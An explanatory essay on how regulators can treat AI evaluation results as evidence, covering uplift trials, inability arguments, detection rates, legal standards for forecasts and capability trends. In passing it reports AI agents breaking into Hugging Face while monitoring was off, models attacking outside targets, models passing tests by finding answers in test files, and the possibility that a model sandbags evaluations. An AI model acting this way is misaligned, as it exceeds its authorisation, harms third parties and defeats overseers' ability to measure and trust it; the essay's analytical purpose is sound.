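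Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a "typical" task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and on the core sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates use more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it partly assumes that the effect on one task is informative about the effect on another. The estimate for the hard tasks therefore depends partly on results from the easier ones.

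### What the trial would mean for a threshold

A regulator might decide that a model crosses the threshold if novices using it complete the core sequence at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. The trial would not settle whether the 2025 models had crossed that threshold, because the interval for the main outcome includes a doubling, no effect, and a large reduction in success.

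The combined estimates also do not rule out a doubling, although they make it look unlikely. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the intervals imply about a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2 for a typical task, and about a 7% chance for the core sequence. This approximation is probably not far off, because it closely reproduces the published probabilities that the models helped at all. Whether a 7% chance is low enough depends on how sure the regulator has to be.

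The trial was too small to answer its question because the tasks were harder than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rates they actually saw, Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

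The same data would have given the regulator a clearer answer under a different threshold. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, suggests in a post for METR (2026) that a future trial might find an uplift of 15 percentage points. If that were the threshold, the 2025 trial would be fairly good evidence that the models fell short, since a standard calculation from the two counts puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 points. A threshold defined as a doubling is much lower, because doubling the starting rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. A drafter who defines a threshold by uplift should therefore specify whether it means a ratio or a difference, and ideally run a pilot first to measure the starting rate.

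Even a much larger trial of the same design would leave some routes to harm untested. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, treated the tasks separately and simplified the cloning work, which would tend to make success easier than it would be for a real novice. Other features may have understated how useful the models could be. Two-fifths of the people with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although photographs might help with troubleshooting. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have changed much. Righetti stresses that the trial covered one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and that trials of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run.

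### Negative results age

Righetti reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, so nobody could repeat it for each release. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can apply to every model. He acknowledges that this only makes sense if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

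How quickly the 2025 result goes out of date depends on why the models helped so little. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better text from a better model might not change much. Hong and colleagues give this explanation some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models also often gave wrong advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. A 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model recommended the right fragments and method. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about current models, though correct advice might still not be enough for a novice to complete the work.

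No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relied on the 2025 trial for its account of novices' laboratory work. It contrasts that trial with a study of eight sets of computer tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A regulator could reasonably treat the result on computer tasks as an early warning, but cannot use it to estimate novices' success in the laboratory.

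Developers can read too much into small studies of newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the study was small, had a significant outlier and was not statistically significant, but still writes that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a trial too small to detect an effect would probably have had the same outcome whether or not the models helped. Comparing one model with another also cannot show that both are harmless, since they might help equally. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

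A regulator can unintentionally encourage this mistake. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study for Amazon that did much of what a regulator should want. The researchers defined who counted as a non-expert and what counted as an attack, and they separated preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings. Expert graders did not know which plans came from people with access to a model. The study confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

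But their definition of "material" requires the uplift to be statistically significant as well as large enough to matter. As a legal test, this would favour the developer that ran the smallest study, because small studies rarely produce significant results. A regulator can avoid this problem by looking at the upper end of the interval. If the threshold is a doubling, a developer would have to show that the highest plausible ratio is below 2. The 2025 trial, with an upper limit of 2.62, would fail that test. Developers would also have a reason to recruit more people.

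### The inability argument

Developers often use tests that a model has failed as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an argument from inability, they reason that any model able to carry out the dangerous task must also be able to do an easier substitute, or proxy, task. Because the model cannot do the proxy task, they conclude that it cannot carry out the dangerous one.

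This form of argument is valid, and it spares evaluators from testing the dangerous task itself. A model that cannot find a simple flaw in an undefended web server is very unlikely to take over a defended company network. The difficulty is showing that the premises are true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind such arguments about existing models: that evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

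The assumption about routes to harm is the hardest to check, because evaluators can't list routes they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be defensible for misuse by criminals, if the evaluators know the field at least as well as the criminals do. A hostile state might know more than the evaluators, and a model acting on its own might find a route they never considered, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with the exposed logging service in OpenAI's simulations. A regulator can partly test the assumption by asking a separate group of experts to list routes to harm without seeing the developer's list. If the experts find several serious routes that the developer missed, there are probably more that neither has found.

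Failing a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy tests. A correlation between performance on the two tasks is not enough. In AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, the first Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, but an attacker who bought a stolen password for the industrial equipment could have skipped that network, so getting through it was not a necessary step. A regulator can look for such cases by giving both the proxy and a harder task to many models and people. If any of them fails the proxy but succeeds at the harder task, the proxy ability is not necessary.

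Failing a biology exam is a better proxy in this respect. A model that gives wrong answers to written questions about virology probably can't guide a novice through virology experiments. Righetti notes that until recently, companies could use such tests to help rule out risks, because models did worse than experts on them. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The 2025 trial showed that a high score on a written test doesn't guarantee much help in the laboratory, but a developer still can't use the inability argument once a model passes the proxy task. The developer then needs direct evidence about the harder task.

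Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption about elicitation may be justifiable for misuse if evaluators have fuller access to the model than an attacker would. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. For a model that might cause harm by itself, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, even though the model might be sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify the assumption in that case.

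Even if all three assumptions hold, the evaluators still need to observe enough failures. "The model cannot do the proxy task" usually means that it failed a certain number of times. Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of 26%, whether the task is the proxy or the dangerous one.

Doubts about the assumptions also add up. If each of the three assumptions is 90% likely to hold, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9^3, or about 73%. If one fails, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model is not necessarily dangerous. A regulator should first ask which assumption is weakest, since a developer may otherwise spend months strengthening one that was already sound.

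Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, with reasons, for outside experts to review. This would take little effort and would help a regulator decide where to direct its own tests. They also want regulators to stop development if the reasons are inadequate. That is much more demanding, since they believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Taken literally, the rule could halt work on frontier models that no test had shown to be dangerous.

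### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

A regulator tests one model after another, so it also needs to know how far past a threshold a new model could get before any test revealed it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale, y, and that evaluators can order their tests along it. The detection rate, r(y), describes how well the tests at level y detect an ability the model really has. They also assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators then estimate how dangerous the model is from the most severe test it passed.

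Under these assumptions the estimate is a lower bound. A model at level 7 might pass tests up to level 5 and fail those at 6 and 7 because of a poor prompt, but it can never pass a test at level 8. If the threshold is at y* and the model has reached y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

*exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y*

When r is constant, this is exp(−r × (y − y*)). It has the same form as the chance of n failures in a row, which is close to exp(−p × n) when p is small. Each extra unit of danger above the threshold adds another chance of detecting the model, as another attempt would.

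Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the detection rate r is 0.5 throughout. The chance that the tests have missed the crossing is 61% when models reach level 6, 37% at level 7 and 8% at level 10. Bova and colleagues simulate a very similar case, in which evaluators who notice the crossing at all do so 1.5 units late on average. With a detection rate four times as high, the average delay falls to 0.5 units.

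Evaluators are more likely to miss a crossing if their tests are good up to a little past the threshold but poor beyond it. When Bova and colleagues cut the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rose to about 40% with the weaker tests. With the stronger tests, it rose from almost zero to only about 10%, because those tests had usually detected the crossing while the model was between levels 5 and 6. When the researchers moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing exceeded 80% in both cases.

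If evaluators spent their whole budget on severe tests, which look for capabilities above the threshold, they would have little idea how fast models were approaching it and less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between severe tests and tests near the level that current models have reached. They also warn that competition between developers will probably cause severe tests to lose funding first. That seems plausible, since a severe test that every current model fails is easy to mistake for a waste of money.

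Bova and colleagues say their numbers are illustrative and their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Abilities do not fall on one scale, because a model can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at biology. A regulator would at least need a separate scale for each threshold. False alarms also happen, for example when a model passes by finding the answers in the test files. If evaluators always base their estimate on the most severe test passed, one false pass near the top of the scale would put the estimate far above the truth.

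The largest gap is that nobody knows the detection rate, r, for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and found it hard to derive a rate from either. A regulator could try to measure the rate for its own tests by training several models to perform a harmless task only when the prompt contains a password, then counting how often testers who don't know the password find the ability. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one acquired in ordinary training. The regulator would also need many such models, since finding the ability in six out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the detection rate.

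## Why a forecast is proved differently from a past event

A test result records something that happened, but regulators often need it to judge something that hasn't happened, such as whether criminals will use a model to attack hospitals. Courts decide whether a past event took place and then treat their answer as certain, but for a future event they can usually only estimate how likely it is.

### Yes or no for the past, a chance for the future

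Lord Diplock explained the difference in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. When a court decides what happened, he said, it treats as certain "anything that is more probable than not". When it awards compensation for what may happen, it estimates how likely that is and adjusts the award to match.

Suppose a driver hits a cyclist, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that he ran a red light. The court finds that he did, and the cyclist gets full compensation for her broken leg, not 60% of it. If she also has a 30% chance of needing a £50,000 operation in ten years, she gets 30% of the cost, or £15,000.

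*Davies v Taylor* (1974) concerned a widow who had left her husband before he died in an accident. She claimed the support she would have received if they had got back together. The trial judge asked whether a reconciliation was more likely than not. The House of Lords thought this was the wrong test, but she lost anyway because the chance of a reconciliation was too slight to count. *McGregor on Damages* (2009) quotes Lord Reid's explanation that people can prove a past event but not a future one: "All that you can do is to evaluate the chance." He saw little difference between a 51% chance and a 49% chance, although that difference decides who wins when the dispute is about a past event.

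Lord Hoffmann later compared the proof of past facts to a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), he said that a court cannot find that something "might have happened". If the court is left in doubt, the side with the burden of proof loses. An AI regulator is in the same position when it investigates a developer's conduct. If it is 60% likely that a company left a bad result out of its report, the regulator may find that the company did so, but it can't cut the fine to 60% to reflect the remaining doubt.

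Questions about what *would* have happened are harder to classify. Lord Diplock grouped them with questions about the future, at least when a court calculates damages. But the majority in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) required proof that a cancer patient would probably have survived with prompt treatment. A doctor's mistake had delayed his treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, and he got nothing for the lost chance.

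Uplift is partly a counterfactual question, since it depends on what the same people would have achieved without the model. Whether a model would have scored higher with better tools is also counterfactual. An AI regulator has an advantage over a court in answering such questions, because an evaluator can rerun a saved model, while nobody can treat a patient again from the beginning. Evaluators should rerun the model where they can, instead of arguing about what the result would have been.

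### Proven facts beneath a prediction

Someone has to decide what evidence can support a forecast, even one that states only a chance. The House of Lords gave the strictest answer in *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996). A 15-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had abused her since she was seven or eight, but a jury acquitted him of rape. The local council still asked a court to place her three younger sisters in care, relying only on the alleged abuse. The court could do this if the sisters were "likely to suffer" significant harm. The judge was suspicious of the man and saw a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth, but he refused the order because he did not find the abuse proved. The House of Lords upheld his decision by three votes to two.

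All five Lords agreed that harm could be "likely" without being more likely than not. Lord Nicholls said a real possibility was enough, as when someone asks whether rain is likely before a walk in the hills. The possibility had to be one that nobody could sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the harm. But he held that the court must base its prediction on facts, and that it must find any disputed fact more likely than not. It must disregard an allegation that fails this test. Otherwise, he argued, people facing a credible accusation would in effect have to disprove it. He allowed a very wide range of facts, including threats and family relationships, and accepted that minor facts could together be enough to show that harm was likely. In this case, though, there were no relevant facts left without the allegation of abuse.

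Lord Browne-Wilkinson disagreed, and gave the example of air-raid wardens in 1940 who receive five unconfirmed reports of aircraft. They cannot prove that any of the aircraft is an enemy bomber, but the fact that five reports came in may well justify a warning. Lord Lloyd, who also dissented, added that evidence too weak to prove an allegation is still evidence. He imagined a family about which social workers had three or four separate concerns, all credible and none proved, and thought the court would be powerless under the majority's rule.

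British courts have kept the rule. In *Re J* (2013), an earlier court had found that either a mother or her former partner had fatally injured their baby, but could not tell which. The UK Supreme Court held that the possibility that she had done it was not enough on its own to predict that she would harm the children in her new family. Similarly, if an AI regulator that followed the rule knew that one of two companies' models had carried out an attack, but not which one, it could not use the attack alone to predict harm from either.

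According to the copy of *In re B* on Stop Injustice Now News (2008), Lord Hoffmann said there was "no conceptual reason" to insist on proof of every fact behind a prediction, and that Lord Browne-Wilkinson's approach might be prudent for air-raid warnings. The House had chosen the stricter rule for care proceedings, where the state may take away someone's children.

### Danger judged from the whole picture

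The House of Lords took a broader approach in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001). The Home Secretary wanted to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion, as a danger to national security. The Home Secretary alleged, among other things, that Rehman had recruited people for militant training and raised money for an armed group abroad. A special tribunal examined the main allegations one by one, found none of them proved to "a high civil balance of probabilities", and allowed Rehman's appeal. The House of Lords unanimously held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question.

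Lord Hoffmann explained that a standard of proof makes sense when the issue is whether something happened. The issue in Rehman's case was the extent of a future risk, which the tribunal could not assess by taking each allegation in turn. The decision-maker had to weigh the probability of harm, the importance of the security interest and the serious consequences for Rehman. The evidence as a whole might show that he was a danger even if it did not prove any particular act.

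This departs less from *In re H* than it first appears to. Lord Slynn said that if the government relies on specific past acts, fairness requires it to prove them to the ordinary civil standard. Lord Hoffmann accepted that evidence must establish a factual basis for the minister's opinion, and that the tribunal could reject an opinion without one. The Home Secretary could not simply assert that Rehman had recruited fighters, but he could point to the undisputed fact that Rehman gave advice and sponsorship to people travelling for training that may have been militant, and ask what that suggested alongside everything else.

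The two cases still differ over evidence that is credible but unproven. Lord Nicholls would leave it out, while under *Rehman* a decision-maker can give it some weight when judging the future.

### What each approach would require of an AI regulator

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to restrict a model because criminals might use it to break into hospitals. The probabilities in this example are invented.

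| Evidence | If only proven facts count | If the whole picture counts |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed logs show the model completing a simulated attack | Include it | Include it |
| An employee says the developer hid a better result, and this is 40% likely to be true | Leave it out | Treat it as a reason for concern, but do not find that the developer hid anything |
| Five unconfirmed reports describe criminals using the model, each 20% likely to be true | Leave each report out | Weigh them together |
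| The developer admits that its monitoring was off for a month | Include it | Include it |

If each of the five reports has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A regulator that accepts only proven facts could therefore find that at least one criminal had used the model, even though it could not say which report was true. But if all five reports repeat the same rumour, the chance is still only 20%. Lord Browne-Wilkinson conceded too much when he said that his five sightings could not logically add up to proof that bombers were coming, because they might have if they were independent.

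Accepting only proven facts can also make a forecast too confident. Suppose the forecast depends on three disputed facts, each 60% likely and independent of the others. The regulator finds each one proved and treats it as certain, although the chance that all three are true is only 0.6^3, or about 22%. A regulator that considers all the evidence together can account for this doubt in its forecast.

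The approach in *Rehman* is better for temporary protective measures, such as more testing before release, because a regulator that discards every credible but unproven warning will miss some real dangers. *In re H* is the better model for a finding that accuses the developer of misconduct, because a company should not have to disprove whatever a former employee says about it. The strongest objection to this stricter rule is also weaker for AI regulation. Lord Browne-Wilkinson worried that in abuse cases often only the child and the abuser know what happened, but a regulator with the right powers can demand the test logs.

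A serious disadvantage of looking at the whole picture is that a regulator can hide a weak case behind it. A developer will find it much harder to answer an unexplained overall impression than a specific allegation. The regulator should therefore list each piece of evidence, say how likely it is to be true, and explain how the forecast would change without it. It should also not assume it will get as much latitude as the Lords gave the Home Secretary, because they stressed national security and the minister's responsibility for it.

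### Forecasts in European merger law

When the European Commission reviews a merger between large companies, it must forecast whether the merger would significantly impede competition, and block it if so. It stopped Tetra Laval, a maker of drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It feared that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to push customers into buying Sidel's machines. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a ruling that the Commission had not proved its case. Agence Europe reported that the Court of Justice agreed with the lower court's explanation of why the evidence was insufficient, incomplete and inconsistent.

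According to the judgment, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, judges should check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and can support the conclusions. The court thought this check even more necessary for a forecast. There is often plenty of evidence about a past event, but to predict a merger's effects the Commission has to imagine several chains of cause and effect and work out which are most likely.

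A forecast that criminals will gain uplift from a model also depends on several steps. They have to get access, get past the model's refusals, receive correct help, and then succeed at something they would otherwise have failed to do. A high test score is evidence for only one of these steps. A regulator that relied only on a high score, or a developer that relied only on a low one, would have incomplete evidence in the court's sense.

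The court returned to merger forecasts in *Commission v CK Telecoms*, and this time considered how likely the harm has to be. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-376/20 P* (2023), the Commission had blocked the mobile network Three from buying O2, a rival in the United Kingdom, in 2016, and the General Court, one level below the Court of Justice, annulled that decision. Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment* (2023) explains that the General Court had required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm to competition, and that the higher court found this too demanding. The Commission only had to show that the harm was more likely than not.

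Another law firm's note, White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission's approach to mergers in oligopolistic markets*, adds that the Commission still needs a "cogent and consistent body of evidence". The judges reasoned that a forward-looking review could not be held to the higher standard. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) argues that the ruling left *Tetra Laval* intact, so the Commission has a lower standard of proof to meet but still needs evidence of the same quality.

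An AI regulator should adopt the demand for complete evidence but be wary of requiring a probability above 50%. If each of the four steps towards uplift is 80% likely, given the steps before it, the whole chain is only about 41% likely and would fail that test. Even a much smaller chance of catastrophe may justify action. A 5% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths, but a regulator that had to show the attack was more likely than not could not act.

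British courts have avoided this problem in child protection. *In re S-B (Children)* (2009) explains that the required likelihood depends on the harm, so a court can act on a smaller chance that a child will be killed than that a child will miss school. Lord Lloyd had already distinguished in *In re H* between how likely the harm must be and how sure the court must be. A law could, for example, require a regulator to show that there is probably at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack.

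### Expert predictions of dangerousness

Forecasts about AI misuse rely heavily on experts, and the American case *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) shows the risk of trusting them too much. A Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, the jury had to find a probability that he would commit more violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would. One put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

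The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two out of three long-term predictions of violence by psychiatrists were wrong. The court allowed such testimony anyway. The majority noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, and trusted the defence to expose its weaknesses to the jury. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought jurors would be too impressed by a medical expert to discount the evidence properly.

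Blackmun had the better argument about a death sentence, but a prediction that is wrong two times out of three can still be informative. If one in ten comparable prisoners would become violent, a group in which one in three would do so is much more dangerous than average. That might justify closer supervision, even though violence is far from certain. Similarly, an expert warning that is usually wrong could justify some extra monitoring of a model but would be a poor reason to ban it.

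A regulator can learn from the case without excluding experts altogether. It should ask them for the probability that a specific outcome will occur by a given date, so that someone can later score the forecast. It should also ask how often their earlier forecasts were right. For biological attacks, they will probably have little to report because there have been so few attacks, and the regulator should then treat their error rate as unknown. An expert who has never tested the model should say so. The same applies to a company scientist who is certain that a model is harmless.

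### Past conduct and false statements

Many disputes about thresholds concern what a developer did, such as whether it ran a test it had promised, which version of the model it tested, and whether it left a result out of its report. A regulator can settle these as ordinary questions about the past, and once it has the logs, it should be able to answer most of them with a yes or no.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety framework. The prohibition does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest statement can still violate the law if it was unreasonable.

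The developer in the earlier example reported a low score on its hacking tasks and left out a second run that was above the developer's own level for concern. The sentence about the first run is true but could still mislead, because readers would conclude that the model was well below that level. If the people who wrote the report did not know about the second run, the company could argue that it acted in good faith. A regulator would then have to decide whether the statement was reasonable, which might depend on whether anyone had asked the testing teams for all their results. The company's defence would be weak if it had arranged not to find out.

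A published forecast is harder to prove false than a statement about a past event. Suppose a developer writes that criminals are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with its model, and a month later they cause one. The attack doesn't prove that the statement was false, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The regulator should look instead at what the company believed and what evidence it had when it wrote the sentence. If its own staff had put the chance at 30% and it published the word "negligible", the statement was probably misleading on the day it appeared, whether or not anyone ever attacks. A regulator can therefore check whether a forecast was honest by examining the company's past conduct, even though it can't yet check the forecast itself.

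These records should also improve later forecasts. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence about risk. This works only if developers report honestly, so there is good reason to enforce the rule on false statements even when nobody has been hurt.

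### What the Hugging Face break-in proves

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A success like this directly proves ability, but only under the conditions at the time.

The agents attacked one company with particular tools and a particular amount of computing power, while OpenAI's token-by-token monitoring was off. The break-in therefore does not prove that the model could have broken into a bank with stronger defences, or that it would have succeeded if someone had been watching and able to stop it.

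The break-in also doesn't show how often break-ins would happen. To estimate that, a regulator needs to know how many comparable tests ended without one. One break-in in 10 tests gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the rate, while one in 1,000 gives about 0.003% to 0.6%. The regulator should count the break-in as one incident, however many agents were involved, because they were taking part in the same test and probably influenced one another. It should also include the tests that nobody would have looked at again if the break-in had not happened, or it will overestimate the rate.

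The incident is an even weaker guide to future conduct. A model's behaviour can change with its instructions. In AISI's tests of Astra, for example, clearer wording almost ended the attacks on outside targets. OpenAI has also tightened its controls since July. A regulator could reasonably forecast a higher risk from similar models than it did before the break-in, but it would have to explain which conditions it expected to recur. An unauthorised attack by a company's own agents is also little evidence of how many criminals would want to use the model, or whether they could get access to it.

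If no incident has occurred, a regulator learns much less. Suppose attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate, and a year passes without one. The average could plausibly still be as high as three a year, by the same reasoning that gives 3/n for a run of n failures. That limit assumes that someone notices every attack and traces it to the model. If investigators trace only one in five, the average could be as high as 15 a year.

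A year with no known attacks should therefore change a regulator's mind only a little. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that criminals are using a model for an average of one serious attack a year, and a 50% chance that they are not using it at all. If every attack would be discovered, a year with no known attacks lowers the first probability to about 27%. If only one attack in five would be discovered, that probability falls only to 45%.

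A clean record may also reflect the circumstances more than the model. Perhaps few people had access, or the safeguards stopped everyone who tried to misuse it. A developer that cites the record as a reason to remove those safeguards is using evidence gathered with them in place to forecast what will happen without them. The model involved in the Hugging Face break-in presumably had the same ability the day before, when its record showed no such incident.

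## Forecasting whether a model will cross before the next test

Developers keep improving their models, so a test result can be out of date before anyone reads it. Scoring one model takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR makes about 1,000 runs, restarts the ones that break and has several people check suspected cheating.

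Some precautions take longer to put in place than a model takes to reach a dangerous threshold. If a company starts securing a model's weights only on the day the model crosses the threshold, someone may already have copied them. A regulator therefore has to estimate the chance that a model will cross before the next test, as a court estimates the chance of a future event.

### What European developers have to forecast

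The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts pooled with other developers.

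Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under the last factor, a developer whose past assessments were too optimistic should need a larger margin. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures before it proceeds.

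Other duties require developers to look ahead by a fixed period. When developers review their safety frameworks, they consider how they expect to build and use models over the next 12 months. Their reports on individual models describe plans for the next six months and how future versions may differ in ability. They must update the report on a top model at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace it within a month.

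These duties would be easier to enforce if the estimates had to include probabilities. A developer can write "between 2027 and 2030" without saying how likely any of those years is, and a regulator could hardly ever show that this was a bad forecast. The measures on timelines also don't require anyone to score the estimates later.

### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast assumes that abilities will keep growing at their recent pace. For software, a regulator could extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

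In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days using its older set of tasks. Most of the difference came from changing the tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, making the trend steeper. AISI used METR's data with an 80% success rate and estimated a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

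AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks has moved even more, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had checked the February figure by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That was a sensible check on the past data, but it couldn't show whether the next models would follow the same trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend, and that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

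### Turning a trend into a safety margin

If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

*2^(t/d)*

A three-month gap between tests with a four-month doubling time gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The choice of trend matters more as the gap gets longer:

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
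| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months (AISI's reading of METR's data) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 24 hours and the regulator tests every three months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests. A model at 24/1.7, or about 14 hours, could then cross the threshold before the next test, so the regulator should act at that point. If the doubling time is 89 days, the regulator should act at about 12 hours. The calculation must also include the time needed to run the next test. Two weeks of testing would raise the factor from 1.7 to 1.8.

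This assumes that the regulator knows the model's current time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this horizon is less certain than the doubling time. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some estimates rest on few attempts and others on a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times are all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

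An error of that size would matter more than three months of growth. To guard against both, the regulator in the example would have to act at about 6 hours instead of 14. At a four-month doubling time, a model whose true horizon was 6 hours would need eight months to reach 24, so the alarm could come much too early. To limit the burden of an early alarm, the regulator might order only an extra test at 6 hours and require the expensive safeguards at 14.

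Even a factor of 2.3 is optimistic for the strongest models. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). At a four-month doubling time, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR later warned that all its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

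AISI has the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's hacking tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A regulator should order harder tasks while current models still fail most of the existing ones, because once scores approach 100% it can no longer measure the trend it needs.

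### Which trend to extend

METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

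In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that test trends greatly overstate what models can do in real research. The data he relies on show a large gap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete about 50% of 12-hour tasks.

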